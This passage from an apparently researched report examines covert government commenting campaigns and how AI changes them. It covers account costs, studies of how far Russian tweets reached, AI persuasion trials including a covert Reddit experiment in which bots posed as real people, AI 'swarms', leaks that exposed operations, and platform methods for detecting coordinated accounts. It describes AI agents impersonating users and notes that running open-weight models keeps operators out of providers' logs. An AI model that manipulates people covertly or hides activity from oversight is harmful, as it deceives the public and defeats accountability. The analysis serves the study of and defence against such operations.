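IntelEye, which says its AI agents were defensive research, bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 were operational, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* (2026), so s is about 0.1. This is the company's own figure, and it may measure something different from the Cambridge tests, because an account can get through registration and still be useless a week later.

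Verification alone is the cheapest product on the market. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that sells several grades of TikTok account, including new accounts, accounts that have passed an identity check and accounts that already have 1,000 followers.

There is no good published figure for k, although it matters as much as the other variables. If platforms removed every account after a single comment, the account cost in the example would rise from $0.25 to $5 per comment. If each account lasted for 200 comments, it would fall to $0.025.

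The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study which found that about €10 would buy 200 fake comments on a typical post. That is five cents each for the text, the account and the posting together, so some sellers must use each account many times. Comments at that price were probably generic, but they were already cheap before most operators had a language model, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

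Money was never much of an obstacle for a state. The STOIC campaign's reported budget of about $2 million would pay for more than 4 million comments at $0.45 each. If the text were free, the same budget would pay for 8 million, but the operator would still have to find people to read them.

### Who saw the Russian tweets

The cost of reaching a reader varies far more than the cost of posting. Tweets that Fish Food's operators generated with a single prompt drew from 57 to over 150,000 views. If each tweet cost the same to post, the cost per view varied by a factor of more than 2,600.

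The best evidence on who reads this material concerns the Internet Research Agency's tweets before the 2016 US election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts that appeared in their timelines from April to November 2016. They estimated from this sample that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts.

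A few people received nearly all of those posts. One per cent of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent's timeline contained no Russian posts. The average timeline contained about four a day, along with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians.

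The agency's posts also went mainly to people who needed no persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came through retweets by people the respondents followed. One per cent of the Russian accounts produced 89 per cent of the posts that appeared in respondents' timelines, so most of them added almost nothing to the agency's reach.

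Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had changed their minds more than others. They compared each person's views on eight policy issues, ideology and how far apart the candidates seemed, before the campaign and again just before the election. They found no meaningful relationship. For all but one of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

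The estimated effect on votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. A 0.78-point shift is as large as his margin in Wisconsin, but the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults. If they vote at the same rate as everyone else, the shift towards him across all voters would be at most about 0.16 points.

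The study by Eady and colleagues is limited to Twitter and uses observational data. A post in a timeline may go unread, and the heavily exposed group was tiny. The researchers also could not measure whether the long public argument about Russian interference damaged Americans' trust in elections. Such damage would count as a success for the agency even if its tweets changed nobody's mind.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, found that interacting with the agency's Twitter accounts had no significant effect on any of six outcomes, which covered hostility to the other party, ideology and which political accounts people followed. Interactions included liking an agency account's post or following someone who mentioned an agency account. In October and November 2017, the researchers had surveyed 1,239 Republicans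 and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They identified interactions using a list of 4,256 agency accounts that Twitter provided.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 44 people in the main analysis first interacted with the agency between the two surveys, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A longer comparison raised the number to 213 but could test only how liberal or conservative people called themselves. Twitter had also suspended many of the accounts by then, and the sample left out independents, who might have been easier to sway. Perhaps the study's most useful finding is that these interactions made up just 0.1 per cent of the likes, mentions and retweets of the people who had them.

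Bail and colleagues also had no control over who interacted with the agency. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* argues that this confounds their estimates, because people who were already polarised were most likely to see the posts. It cites a working paper that did find changes in the behaviour of users contacted by the agency's bots, though that finding is correlational.

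### Changing the subject

Persuasion may be the wrong thing to measure. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, interviewed in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), think that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. King and colleagues inferred a similar aim from the Zhanggong emails but couldn't measure whether it worked.

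Warren and Linvill measured how much discussion on X was about 11 invented stories of luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had planted the stories. Many of them contained a word that nobody had previously used alongside Zelenskyy's name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts that contained both. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8 per cent of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X.

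As Linvill says, a marketing company would be proud of that share. But a count of posts containing "Cartier" presumably includes people mocking or debunking the story, and the researchers picked well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. The campaign also relied on influencers, rather than cheap commenting accounts, to introduce each story to communities that wanted to believe it. The operators had therefore arranged distribution before anyone else repeated the story.

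### Experiments in which models persuaded people

Models can clearly persuade people who engage with them. The experiment closest to covert commenting took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView from accounts posing as ordinary users. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. The first used only the original post. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the poster's history. The third came from a model trained on replies that had won deltas, which users award to replies that change their view.

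The first two won deltas 17 and 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. The model trained to fit in with the community won them only 9 per cent of the time, so fitting in did not make the replies more convincing. The researchers reported that nobody on the forum raised a suspicion that the comments were AI-generated.

The comparison makes the models look somewhat more persuasive than they were. Software drafted 16 replies to each post and another model chose the best, while the human figure includes comments of any quality. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded more than half of them because the posts were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. Users award deltas to acknowledge a good argument,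 in a forum that exists for that purpose, so a delta may not mean a lasting change of mind.

The experiment caused a serious ethical dispute because the forum's users had not consented to it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers wrote that one of them had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

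The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that the researchers would not publish their results and that the university promised stricter ethical review.

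In 2019, Bail and colleagues considered a similar design, a field experiment that would send out troll-style messages. They wrote that it might be the most valid way to measure the messages' effect, but ruled it out as highly unethical. This is partly why good evidence about covert comments is scarce.

The largest trials avoided the problem by recruiting volunteers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven percentage points and the conversation by about ten. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o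 remained.

Facts and evidence worked best, whether or not they were accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The researchers also had a small open-weight model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a separate model, trained to predict how far a reply would shift opinion, picked the best one. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to get around model providers' safeguards, although the model that picked the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service.

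*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

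AI can change people's actions as well as their survey answers. In the same series of experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, including petition signing.

### Captive subjects and passing readers

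People in these trials agreed to take part, usually for a fee, and had to exchange at least two messages before leaving. In the 2025 trials, the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants weren't scrolling through other posts, and the researchers asked for their opinions as soon as the conversation ended. The r/ChangeMyView users weren't paid, but they had asked strangers to argue with them.

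A passing reader sees a comment among dozens of others, may skip it and will probably not reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own results. People may not willingly sustain demanding political discussions outside a survey, which they call a critical bottleneck.

If a conversation shifts opinion by ten points, but only one in a hundred people who come across a thread stops to have one, the average shift among everyone who came across it is a tenth of a point. A study like Eady and colleagues' could not detect an effect that small. Large effects in trials are therefore consistent with no measurable effect on Twitter.

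A fake commenter also has to write at a believable length and speed. In the 2026 experiments, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. An astroturfing account that posted 300-word replies within a second would keep the advantage but would hardly pass for a person.

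Still, tying with coached debating champions is a high standard for a government commenter. Those debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, about twice the 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public. A tired worker with 200 comments to write before the shift ends is probably closer to the public. A model could therefore make the comments considerably more persuasive to readers who stop to argue, even at the length a person would write.

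Private messages suit this better than public threads because a person who answers one has already decided to give it attention. The agent that impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram held this kind of conversation. Verified accounts on messaging services cost several times as much as those on X, but a dollar is little to pay for a nine-minute conversation with a chosen target.

### The dispute over AI swarms

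Some researchers expect AI to remove the limit on distribution as well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little supervision and can work across platforms.

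In their account, the main danger is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so many apparently independent voices can influence someone whom no single argument would convince. A swarm could also test huge numbers of messages and spread the ones people respond to much faster than a human team could.

Schroeder and colleagues cite the finding that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the Internet Research Agency's content. They treat it as an example of the limits of human-run operations, which AI could help to overcome. The Russian figures don't clearly support this view. The agency posted over 10 million tweets, so it had plenty of text. Its problem was that it had very few accounts that anybody wanted to retweet. An AI swarm would have to produce more accounts that people want to retweet, and writing faster doesn't guarantee that.

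AI-written text might make credible accounts cheaper to build. Savchuk and her colleagues had to write their fortune-teller's blog themselves. Suppose a worker paid $20 for an eight-hour day spends ten minutes a day for three months giving a persona hobbies, friends and a history. That takes 15 hours and costs $37.50, many times the price of phone verification. A model writing three posts a day at a cent each would cost $2.70 over the same period. This saving is a much better argument for the swarm position than the falling cost of a single comment, because a believable persona could last longer and win real followers.

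A swarm also wouldn't always need a large audience. On a municipal forum with thirty regular users, a dozen invented neighbours could look like the majority. Harassment needs even less reach, because the victim is likely to read much of the abuse. Schroeder and colleagues warn of thousands of AI personas that adapt their abuse to the target's responses to drive critics out of public life. The young Malaysians who stopped discussing politics online did so under much cruder pressure.

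Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and one effect they predict could work against the swarms. If AI-written posts flood social media, ranking algorithms and users may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. It would then be harder for new fake accounts to get attention, and established influencers would become more valuable to anyone with a message to spread.

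There is little direct evidence about swarms. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and measured shifts in belief, but the people holding those beliefs were also simulated. IntelEye's agents left comments to boost engagement, and its co-founder said they were not very successful. But the company denies running influence campaigns, so it had a reason to play down their effect.

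According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told The New York Times that state-backed groups in China and Iran had also used AI agents. They said the agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. If the officials are right, state-backed groups have gone further with agents than the model providers' reports suggest. But The Jerusalem Post's summary gives no figures for how many people saw the posts or believed them.

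In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a review published in October, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but finds it still an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The case of a Russian-linked site studied in *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) fits this view. After the site began using AI, it doubled its output and its articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The extra articles help the operators only if people read them.

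For public comments, distribution still looks like the main limit. Every measured campaign with a large audience relied on one that someone else already had, and the evidence against this view is mostly about what agents could do. Distribution limits campaigns less in small forums, private messages and harassment, where an operator can reach the intended reader without a following.

Chatbots may offer another way around the problem of getting readers' attention. In October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate will probably read the answer, so an operator who can get a falsehood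 into that answer doesn't need the reader to notice a comment.

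## How the operations were exposed

Most of the best-documented operations became public because an insider talked or an office's files leaked. Both kinds of disclosure depend on people, and a campaign that uses a language model needs fewer of them.

| What first revealed it | Case | Began | Exposed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists hired by mistake | Internet Research Agency, work aimed at Russians | 2013 | September 2013 | Months |
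| Journalists | Cyber Front Z | March 2022 | March 2022 | Ten days from the job advertisements |
| Insider's tip | South Korea's intelligence service | About 2010 | December 2012 | About two years |
| Leak | Zhanggong | By February 2013 | December 2014 | At least 22 months |
| Leak | GoLaxy, a Chinese contractor | By 2020 | August 2025 | About five years |
| Trial for another offence | Rosmah Mansor's cybertroopers | 2012 | September 2020 | About eight years |
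| Criminal investigation | Russian bot farm on X | 2022 | July 2024 | About two years |
| Outside researchers | Malaysian network linked to the police | Not known | August 2022 | Not known |
| Platform employee | Honduras and Azerbaijan | Not known | 2019–20 | Not known |
| Model provider | Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi | October 2025 | February 2026 | About four months |

The outside researchers were the Clemson team, and the platform employee was Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook. Rosmah's case came out almost by accident, in a bribery trial unrelated to cybertroopers.

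These delays start from each operation's earliest known date, so some are probably too short. The table also omits operations that nobody has discovered, which makes exposure look quicker than it is. Exposure doesn't necessarily stop an operation. Russian journalists described the Internet Research Agency's office in 2013, three years before the agency's campaign around the American election.

### South Korea's intelligence service in court

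On 11 December 2012, eight days before South Korea's presidential election, opposition politicians and officials arrived at a flat in Seoul. A former employee of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) had told the opposition party that an NIS agent was posting comments against its candidate, Moon Jae-in. The agent locked herself in the flat for about two days. On 16 December the police announced that they had found no evidence of such comments, and three days later the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, narrowly won.

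In June 2013, prosecutors charged Won Sei-hoon, who had run the NIS from 2009 until that March. The courts agreed that he had ordered political comments but disagreed about whether he had meant to sway the election. In September 2014, a district court gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years for illegal political activity, as South China Morning Post's *Former South Korea spy chief handed suspended jail term* (2014) reported. The judges did not think prosecutors had proved that he directly sought to influence the result, according to Naharnet's *Former S.Korea Spy Chief Jailed for Election Meddling*.

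The Seoul High Court disagreed in February 2015 and jailed Won for three years. Its verdict, quoted by The Korea Herald, found that the agency had "interfered in public's decision-making" and neglected its legal duty of impartiality. That July the Supreme Court ordered a retrial, ruling that the High Court should not have admitted two text files that had helped investigators tie Twitter accounts to the agency. The files came from an agent's email account. The retrial ended in August 2017 with a four-year sentence, as reported in South China Morning Post's *South Korea's former spy chief jailed for election meddling* (2017). The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in April 2018.

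Press reports of the 2015 verdict give two very different totals. McGrath (2015) reports at least 274,800 comments in *Former intelligence chief in South Korea jailed*, of which 110,000 broke the election law because they appeared after Park became her party's candidate.

Staff of the agency's Psychological Operations Unit were among those posting. Asia Economy's *Former NIS Comment Chief Yuseongok Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months* reports that the Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for Yoo Seong-ok, who was accused of conspiring with Won to have the unit praise the government and defame opposition politicians. The charges included causing a loss of state funds.

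The agency had also used civilians. In August 2017, three months after Moon became president, an internal NIS inquiry confirmed that as many as 30 outside teams had worked for the agency over two years, according to Snopes' *South Korean Agency Confirms Efforts to Sway 2012 Election* (2017). Snopes wrote that the agency had confirmed influencing the election "successfully", but the number of teams doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

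Won's second trial covered the hiring of civilians to write comments, along with other offences such as bribing a former president with agency money, Business Recorder reported. In February 2020 a court sentenced him to seven years (Cho, *'Political Conspiracy' Former NIS Chief Won Sei-hoon Sentenced to 7 Years*). The appeal court upheld the sentence and said that many NIS employees had been unable to refuse his illegal orders and had been criminally punished themselves (Asia Economy, *'Political Manipulation' Won Se-hoon Sentenced to 7 Years in Appeal Trial*). A retrial later raised the sentence to nine years (Ujasusi Blog, *South Korea*).

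Won's first two convictions came while Park was president, so they are hard to dismiss as a new government's revenge on the old one. Full confirmation of the civilian teams did not come until nearly five years after the tip, once the candidate they had opposed was in office and the agency had investigated itself.

### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of Chinese PDFs. Goldstein first took them for spam but realised they were a leak after pasting passages into a language model, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The 399 pages came from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company with nearly 1,000 employees. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the leaker was apparently an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions.

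The files describe a system called GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. They include a script, apparently written in 2020, for presenting it to leaders of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the script, GoLaxy's presenter says a team of about 50 has built up several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, and that software can post, comment and repost from them in batches. The system could also reword one text into several versions with the same meaning. A related text lists state bodies already using parts of the technology, including the Ministry of State Security and military intelligence.

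The presenter had good reason to impress the academy's leaders, so the admissions in the script are more believable than the boasts. According to the script, the team had no national project funding and had taken only "the first step" of a long march.

Other pages suggest that step was small. Under scheduling rules from November 2020, several bots could post the same message at once, but no bot could repeat it within four hours. Each task occupied a bot for five minutes, and the designers wanted to allow ten. At ten minutes per task, a bot could post at most 144 times a day, fewer than the 200 comments Cyber Front Z expected from a person. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the team had too few internet addresses. A staffing plan for 2021 assigned only one person to raising accounts and set a target of ten academic papers.

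Of the dated files, the later ones are mostly about monitoring. A specification from March 2024 covers searching, tracking and reporting on online discussion, with a template for following the American presidential election, but its list of functions does not include posting. A weekly report on Taiwan from December 2023 counted 634,448 posts and interactions, and advised mobilising an "internet army" to rebut the ruling party's claim that the opposition was selling out Taiwan. The report doesn't identify this army, and either people or GoPro could equally have written its comments.

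Goldstein and a Vanderbilt colleague, Brett Benson, went much further in a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), writing that GoLaxy was already conducting operations in which AI-generated narratives would slip unnoticed into everyday discussion. The New York Times found descriptions of campaigns in the files, including one that used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy. But the newspaper could not tell whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically, or how well any of the campaigns had worked.

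Some accounts of the leak also combine evidence from different dates. The Record describes GoLaxy as using DeepSeek's models to animate its personas. But The New York Times found the DeepSeek connection on the company's public website, and most of the dated documents in the leak are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The leaked files are therefore poor evidence of what GoLaxy's personas could do by 2025, which may be much more than the files show.

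*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found that they were at an early stage and not yet running sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg also searched Chinese company websites and procurement records and found that GoLaxy was one of many firms selling such services. One rival product, "Army Dog", assigns tasks to human commenters, gives them talking points and tracks their work. Ohlberg concludes that most systems still depend on people and that fully autonomous ones are largely in testing.

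The files contain profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, but these are not evidence that GoLaxy posted comments aimed at American voters. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, and called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise". That claim of independence is hard to reconcile with the presentation script, whose speaker represents a laboratory at one of the academy's institutes. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) also found that one of the company's directors was a vice-president of Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker. GoLaxy began deleting references to its government work from its website after reporters contacted it. The deletions make the documents look more authentic, but Defense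 One (2025) noted that there is still no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company.

### Witnesses, paperwork and logs

These cases suggest that using AI should make an operation easier to hide, because fewer people know about it. A hosted model partly offsets this, since its provider can read the operators' requests. If the operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider has a record of those requests.

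A simple calculation shows how much these changes could matter. Suppose each person who knows about an operation has a chance q of exposing it in any given year, and the model provider has a chance p. With n people, the chance that the operation is still secret after t years is

(1 − q)^(n·t) × (1 − p)^t

If q is 0.5 per cent and no provider is involved, an office of 300 people has about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret for two years, and a team of five has a 95 per cent chance. If the five use a hosted model and its provider has a 50 per cent chance each year of exposing them, their chance falls to 24 per cent. Moving to an open-weight model brings it back to 95 per cent.

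These inputs are invented, and people don't leak independently, since a pay dispute can give a whole office the same motive. The result is very sensitive to q. Where leaking means a long prison sentence, q might be only 0.01 per cent, and the office of 300 would have a 94 per cent chance of staying secret even without AI. Replacing writers with software would therefore reduce the risk of exposure most in countries where employees can safely talk to a journalist or a prosecutor.

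The Chinese "cyber special operations" are a good test because they combined a large staff with AI. None of the hundreds of operators is known to have come forward, and the exposure came from one person's ChatGPT account. OpenAI then checked that person's status reports against public evidence. One report mentioned the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published dissidents' personal details. In 2024, OpenAI had found a site with that name on its logo and linked it to an earlier Chinese influence operation.

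This supports the idea that a provider's log can expose an operation when there is no witness. But the log recorded the paperwork, and the posts that OpenAI found online apparently came from elsewhere. If the user had edited the reports with one of the open-weight models that the unit reportedly ran locally, OpenAI would have had no record of them. The Russian operators in Latin America also used ChatGPT mainly to write to a superior, and they left the same kind of record.

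The network that Anthropic linked to Emirati officials is closer to what a small AI-run operation might look like. One operator managed about 300 accounts, so perhaps nobody else could have leaked the details. Without Claude's logs, investigators would have had to work from the accounts themselves.

Providers can also find an operation earlier than a witness would. Anthropic reported nine influence operations in September 2026 and said it may see one "while the operation is still being built", according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). A clerk in Zhanggong could leak emails only after they had been written. But a provider may see only one user's requests and never learn who pays that user, while a disgruntled employee might know.

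Running a model privately doesn't get rid of all the paperwork, either, because somebody still has to build the system, sell it and persuade a client to renew the contract. GoLaxy's leaked files include sales targets, staffing plans and software specifications, which had little to do with writing comments. In 2024 an anonymous leaker posted more than 500 documents from another Chinese contractor, whose work included hacking and harassing dissidents (Michigan Public's *Leaked document trove shows a Chinese hacking scheme focused on harassing dissidents* (2024)). A third company, Geedge Networks, which makes censorship and surveillance systems, had a massive leak in 2025.

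Contractors may therefore remain a weak point for governments that buy AI systems. This would change if a few officials could set up their own system with an open-weight model and an AI agent to write the software. They would not need a supplier, and they might never write about the project to anyone else.

### Which operations stay hidden

The known cases are not a random sample. Benson and Goldstein (2026) observe in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that authoritarian systems rarely expose their internal discussions, and they treat the GoLaxy and Geedge leaks as unusual chances to see them. South Korea had a rival party to receive the tip and courts willing to convict a spy chief. In Malaysia, the police investigated the allegation against themselves, and no result has appeared. The main difference between the two countries may be who could investigate, even though their public records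 make South Korea look like the worse offender.

Ohlberg notes that local agencies in China often publish procurement records, while military and intelligence units typically do not disclose detailed ones. Outsiders may therefore know more about hospitals and district offices than about the bodies with the greatest resources.

Known cases also over-represent careless operators. Cyber Front Z advertised for staff and hired a journalist, and the police user in China gave an American company the unit's status reports. An operator who avoided both mistakes would be less likely to be among the known cases, so it is risky to conclude from them that governments are generally bad at this work.

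It is less clear whether the sample understates or overstates how many people the comments reach. A skilled operation might win a large audience without anyone detecting it. But large audiences attract researchers and reporters, so a network that nobody reads can run for years without anyone bothering to expose it.

The number of known cases also depends on how many people are looking for them. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had dismantled teams at the State Department, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency that warned the public about foreign influence campaigns. If fewer cases are exposed as a result, that won't mean governments are running fewer campaigns.

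Nobody knows how many operations there have been, so nobody can calculate what share has been found. The South Korean case suggests how much a thorough investigation can miss. Keller and colleagues started with the 1,008 Twitter accounts in the court records and identified another 921 that behaved like them. If all 921 belonged to the campaign, prosecutors had found only 52 per cent of its accounts, even with access to agents' emails.

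## How platforms detect coordinated accounts, and what AI-written comments change

Platforms can find a network of paid commenters without a leak or a witness by looking for signs of coordination, such as accounts that opened on the same day, used the same computer or posted the same sentence. The truth of the comments matters much less. Meta bases its rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour on deception and coordination, not on what accounts post. It can therefore remove a comment praising the police if it came from a fake account in an organised network, even though it would allow the same comment from a fan.

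### From registration to attribution

Coordinated accounts leave their earliest traces when they are opened. South Korean intelligence agents routinely created 20 or more Twitter accounts at a time. Twitter numbered new accounts in order, so even outsiders could later see that many of the agents' accounts were opened in batches. In August 2026 Meta reported acting against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to hold until they looked old enough to use. Meta listed this case under fraud and did not link it to a government.

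A platform can also check whether accounts share devices or internet connections, which outsiders normally can't see. The South Korean court relied on a similar link when it treated accounts connected in TweetDeck, an application for running several Twitter accounts at once, as belonging to the intelligence service. A shared internet connection proves little by itself, since everyone in a student hall may use the same one.

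Posting hours offer another clue, although many honest people also post from work. The Malaysian network that Meta linked to the police was busiest on weekdays and paused for lunch. The South Korean agents also kept office hours, while ordinary users tweeted more in the evenings and at weekends. The agents' tweets dropped suddenly when the operation came to light, even though other users were tweeting more as the election approached.

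An account's history can also be a sign of coordination. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta found Pages that had posted genuine news for months and then all changed their names at once, shortly before a campaign began. One name change wouldn't be suspicious, but many at the same time suggest a single operator. Meta linked the Pages to people in Russia.

Software can compare what accounts posted and group those with improbable overlaps. Human investigators then have to work out what each group is, because a fan club or a set of newspapers using the same news agency can also look coordinated.

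Finding a group of linked accounts doesn't show who is paying for them, so attribution needs further evidence. Meta attributed two of the networks in its August report to ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. It also connected ANO Dialog with Doppelganger, an older Russian campaign, partly because both had hired the same contractor. In another case, Meta traced 1,259 accounts to people in Israel and concluded that they were probably working for several clients, but it didn't name the clients.

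### How a coordination network works

Outside researchers can do the comparison step with public posts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) lists several ways to measure similarity, but the procedure is much the same for all of them:

1. List each account's actions, such as the links it shared and when.
2. For every pair of accounts, count the actions that match within a set time.
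3. Adjust for how much each account posts, and keep only the strongest links between accounts.
4. Look for groups of accounts that these links connect.

Suppose three accounts share local news stories on the same day.

| Story | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory opening | 09.02 | 09.03 | 20.10 |
| Road repairs | 09.40 | 09.41 | 09.44 |
| Minister's visit | 11.15 | 11.15 | – |
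| School prize | 14.05 | – | – |
| New clinic | – | 15.30 | – |
| Football result | – | – | 18.20 |
| Bus timetable | – | – | 21.00 |

With a time window of five minutes, A and B match on three stories. A simple measure of similarity is the number of matches divided by the number of different actions the pair took. A and B took four actions each, so their similarity is 3/(4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. C matches each of the others only on the road repairs, so its similarity to each is 1/(4 + 4 − 1), or about 0.14. Keeping only links of at least 0.5 groups A with B and leaves out C.

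Without the time window, the factory story would also count as a match between A and C, raising their similarity to 2/6, or 0.33, even though C may simply have read the news after work.

Three shared stories are far too few to accuse anybody of coordinating. Even with more data, two people may overlap because a story is popular or because they both post constantly. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) try to correct for both in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*.

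To adjust for popularity, they multiply each count by a rarity weight, ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 gets a weight of about 1.1, and a link shared by only two gets about 8.5. They then compute the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same mix of items.

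One method adjusts for how active accounts are by estimating how similar two accounts would be by chance. It assigns items such as hashtags to accounts at random 100,000 times, keeping each account's number of posts and each item's popularity roughly the same. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, so a fixed threshold would have treated them alike. But fewer than 1 per cent of the random comparisons produced so high a score for the less active pair, compared with more than 90 per cent for the busier pair.

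Silva and colleagues combined the evidence from retweets, hashtags and links and tested several versions of the method on nine operations that platforms had attributed to state-linked actors. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it scored almost 1 on a Venezuelan operation and only 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it tended to rank genuine users as more suspicious.

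The method also works only on accounts that post a fair amount. In one Chinese operation, only 124 of 699 accounts had posted enough to compare, so the method could not have detected coordination among the rest.

### The test against South Korea's court records

Researchers usually test detection methods on accounts that a platform has already caught, so they can't be sure that the labels are right or complete. South Korea's trial provided a better list, because prosecutors took the account names from intelligence agents' emails. Keller and colleagues looked for these accounts in a 10 per cent sample of tweets from June to December 2012. The sample included 75 million tweets from accounts with their language set to Korean, of which about 195,000 came from 702 of the agents' accounts.

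To find coordination, they looked for accounts that retweeted one another, posted the same original text within a minute of each other ("co-tweeting"), or retweeted the same third party within a minute of each other ("co-retweeting").

The agents made little effort to hide the copying. Of their roughly 100,000 original tweets in the sample, about 45,000 appeared on more than one of their accounts. More than half of these repeats appeared in the same second, and over 85 per cent within a minute. When Keller and colleagues mapped the links between accounts, the resulting groups largely matched the court records of which agent ran which accounts.

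They then used the same traces to look for accounts that the court had missed. Co-tweeting produced 662 suspects, co-retweeting 440, and a rule about retweeting known accounts 204, with much overlap. The article gives the total as 921 in its introduction but 834 in its results. The court's 1,008 account names belong to only 716 distinct accounts. The court records covered about 46 per cent of the known and suspected accounts on the lower counts, and 52 per cent on the higher ones.

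There is good evidence that many of the suspected accounts belonged to the campaign. They tweeted at similar hours to the known accounts and used similar keywords. When the researchers checked later, fewer than 10 per cent were still active, compared with 40 per cent of a random sample of users. Prosecutors had also tried to add tweets from 400 more accounts to the evidence, but the judge refused.

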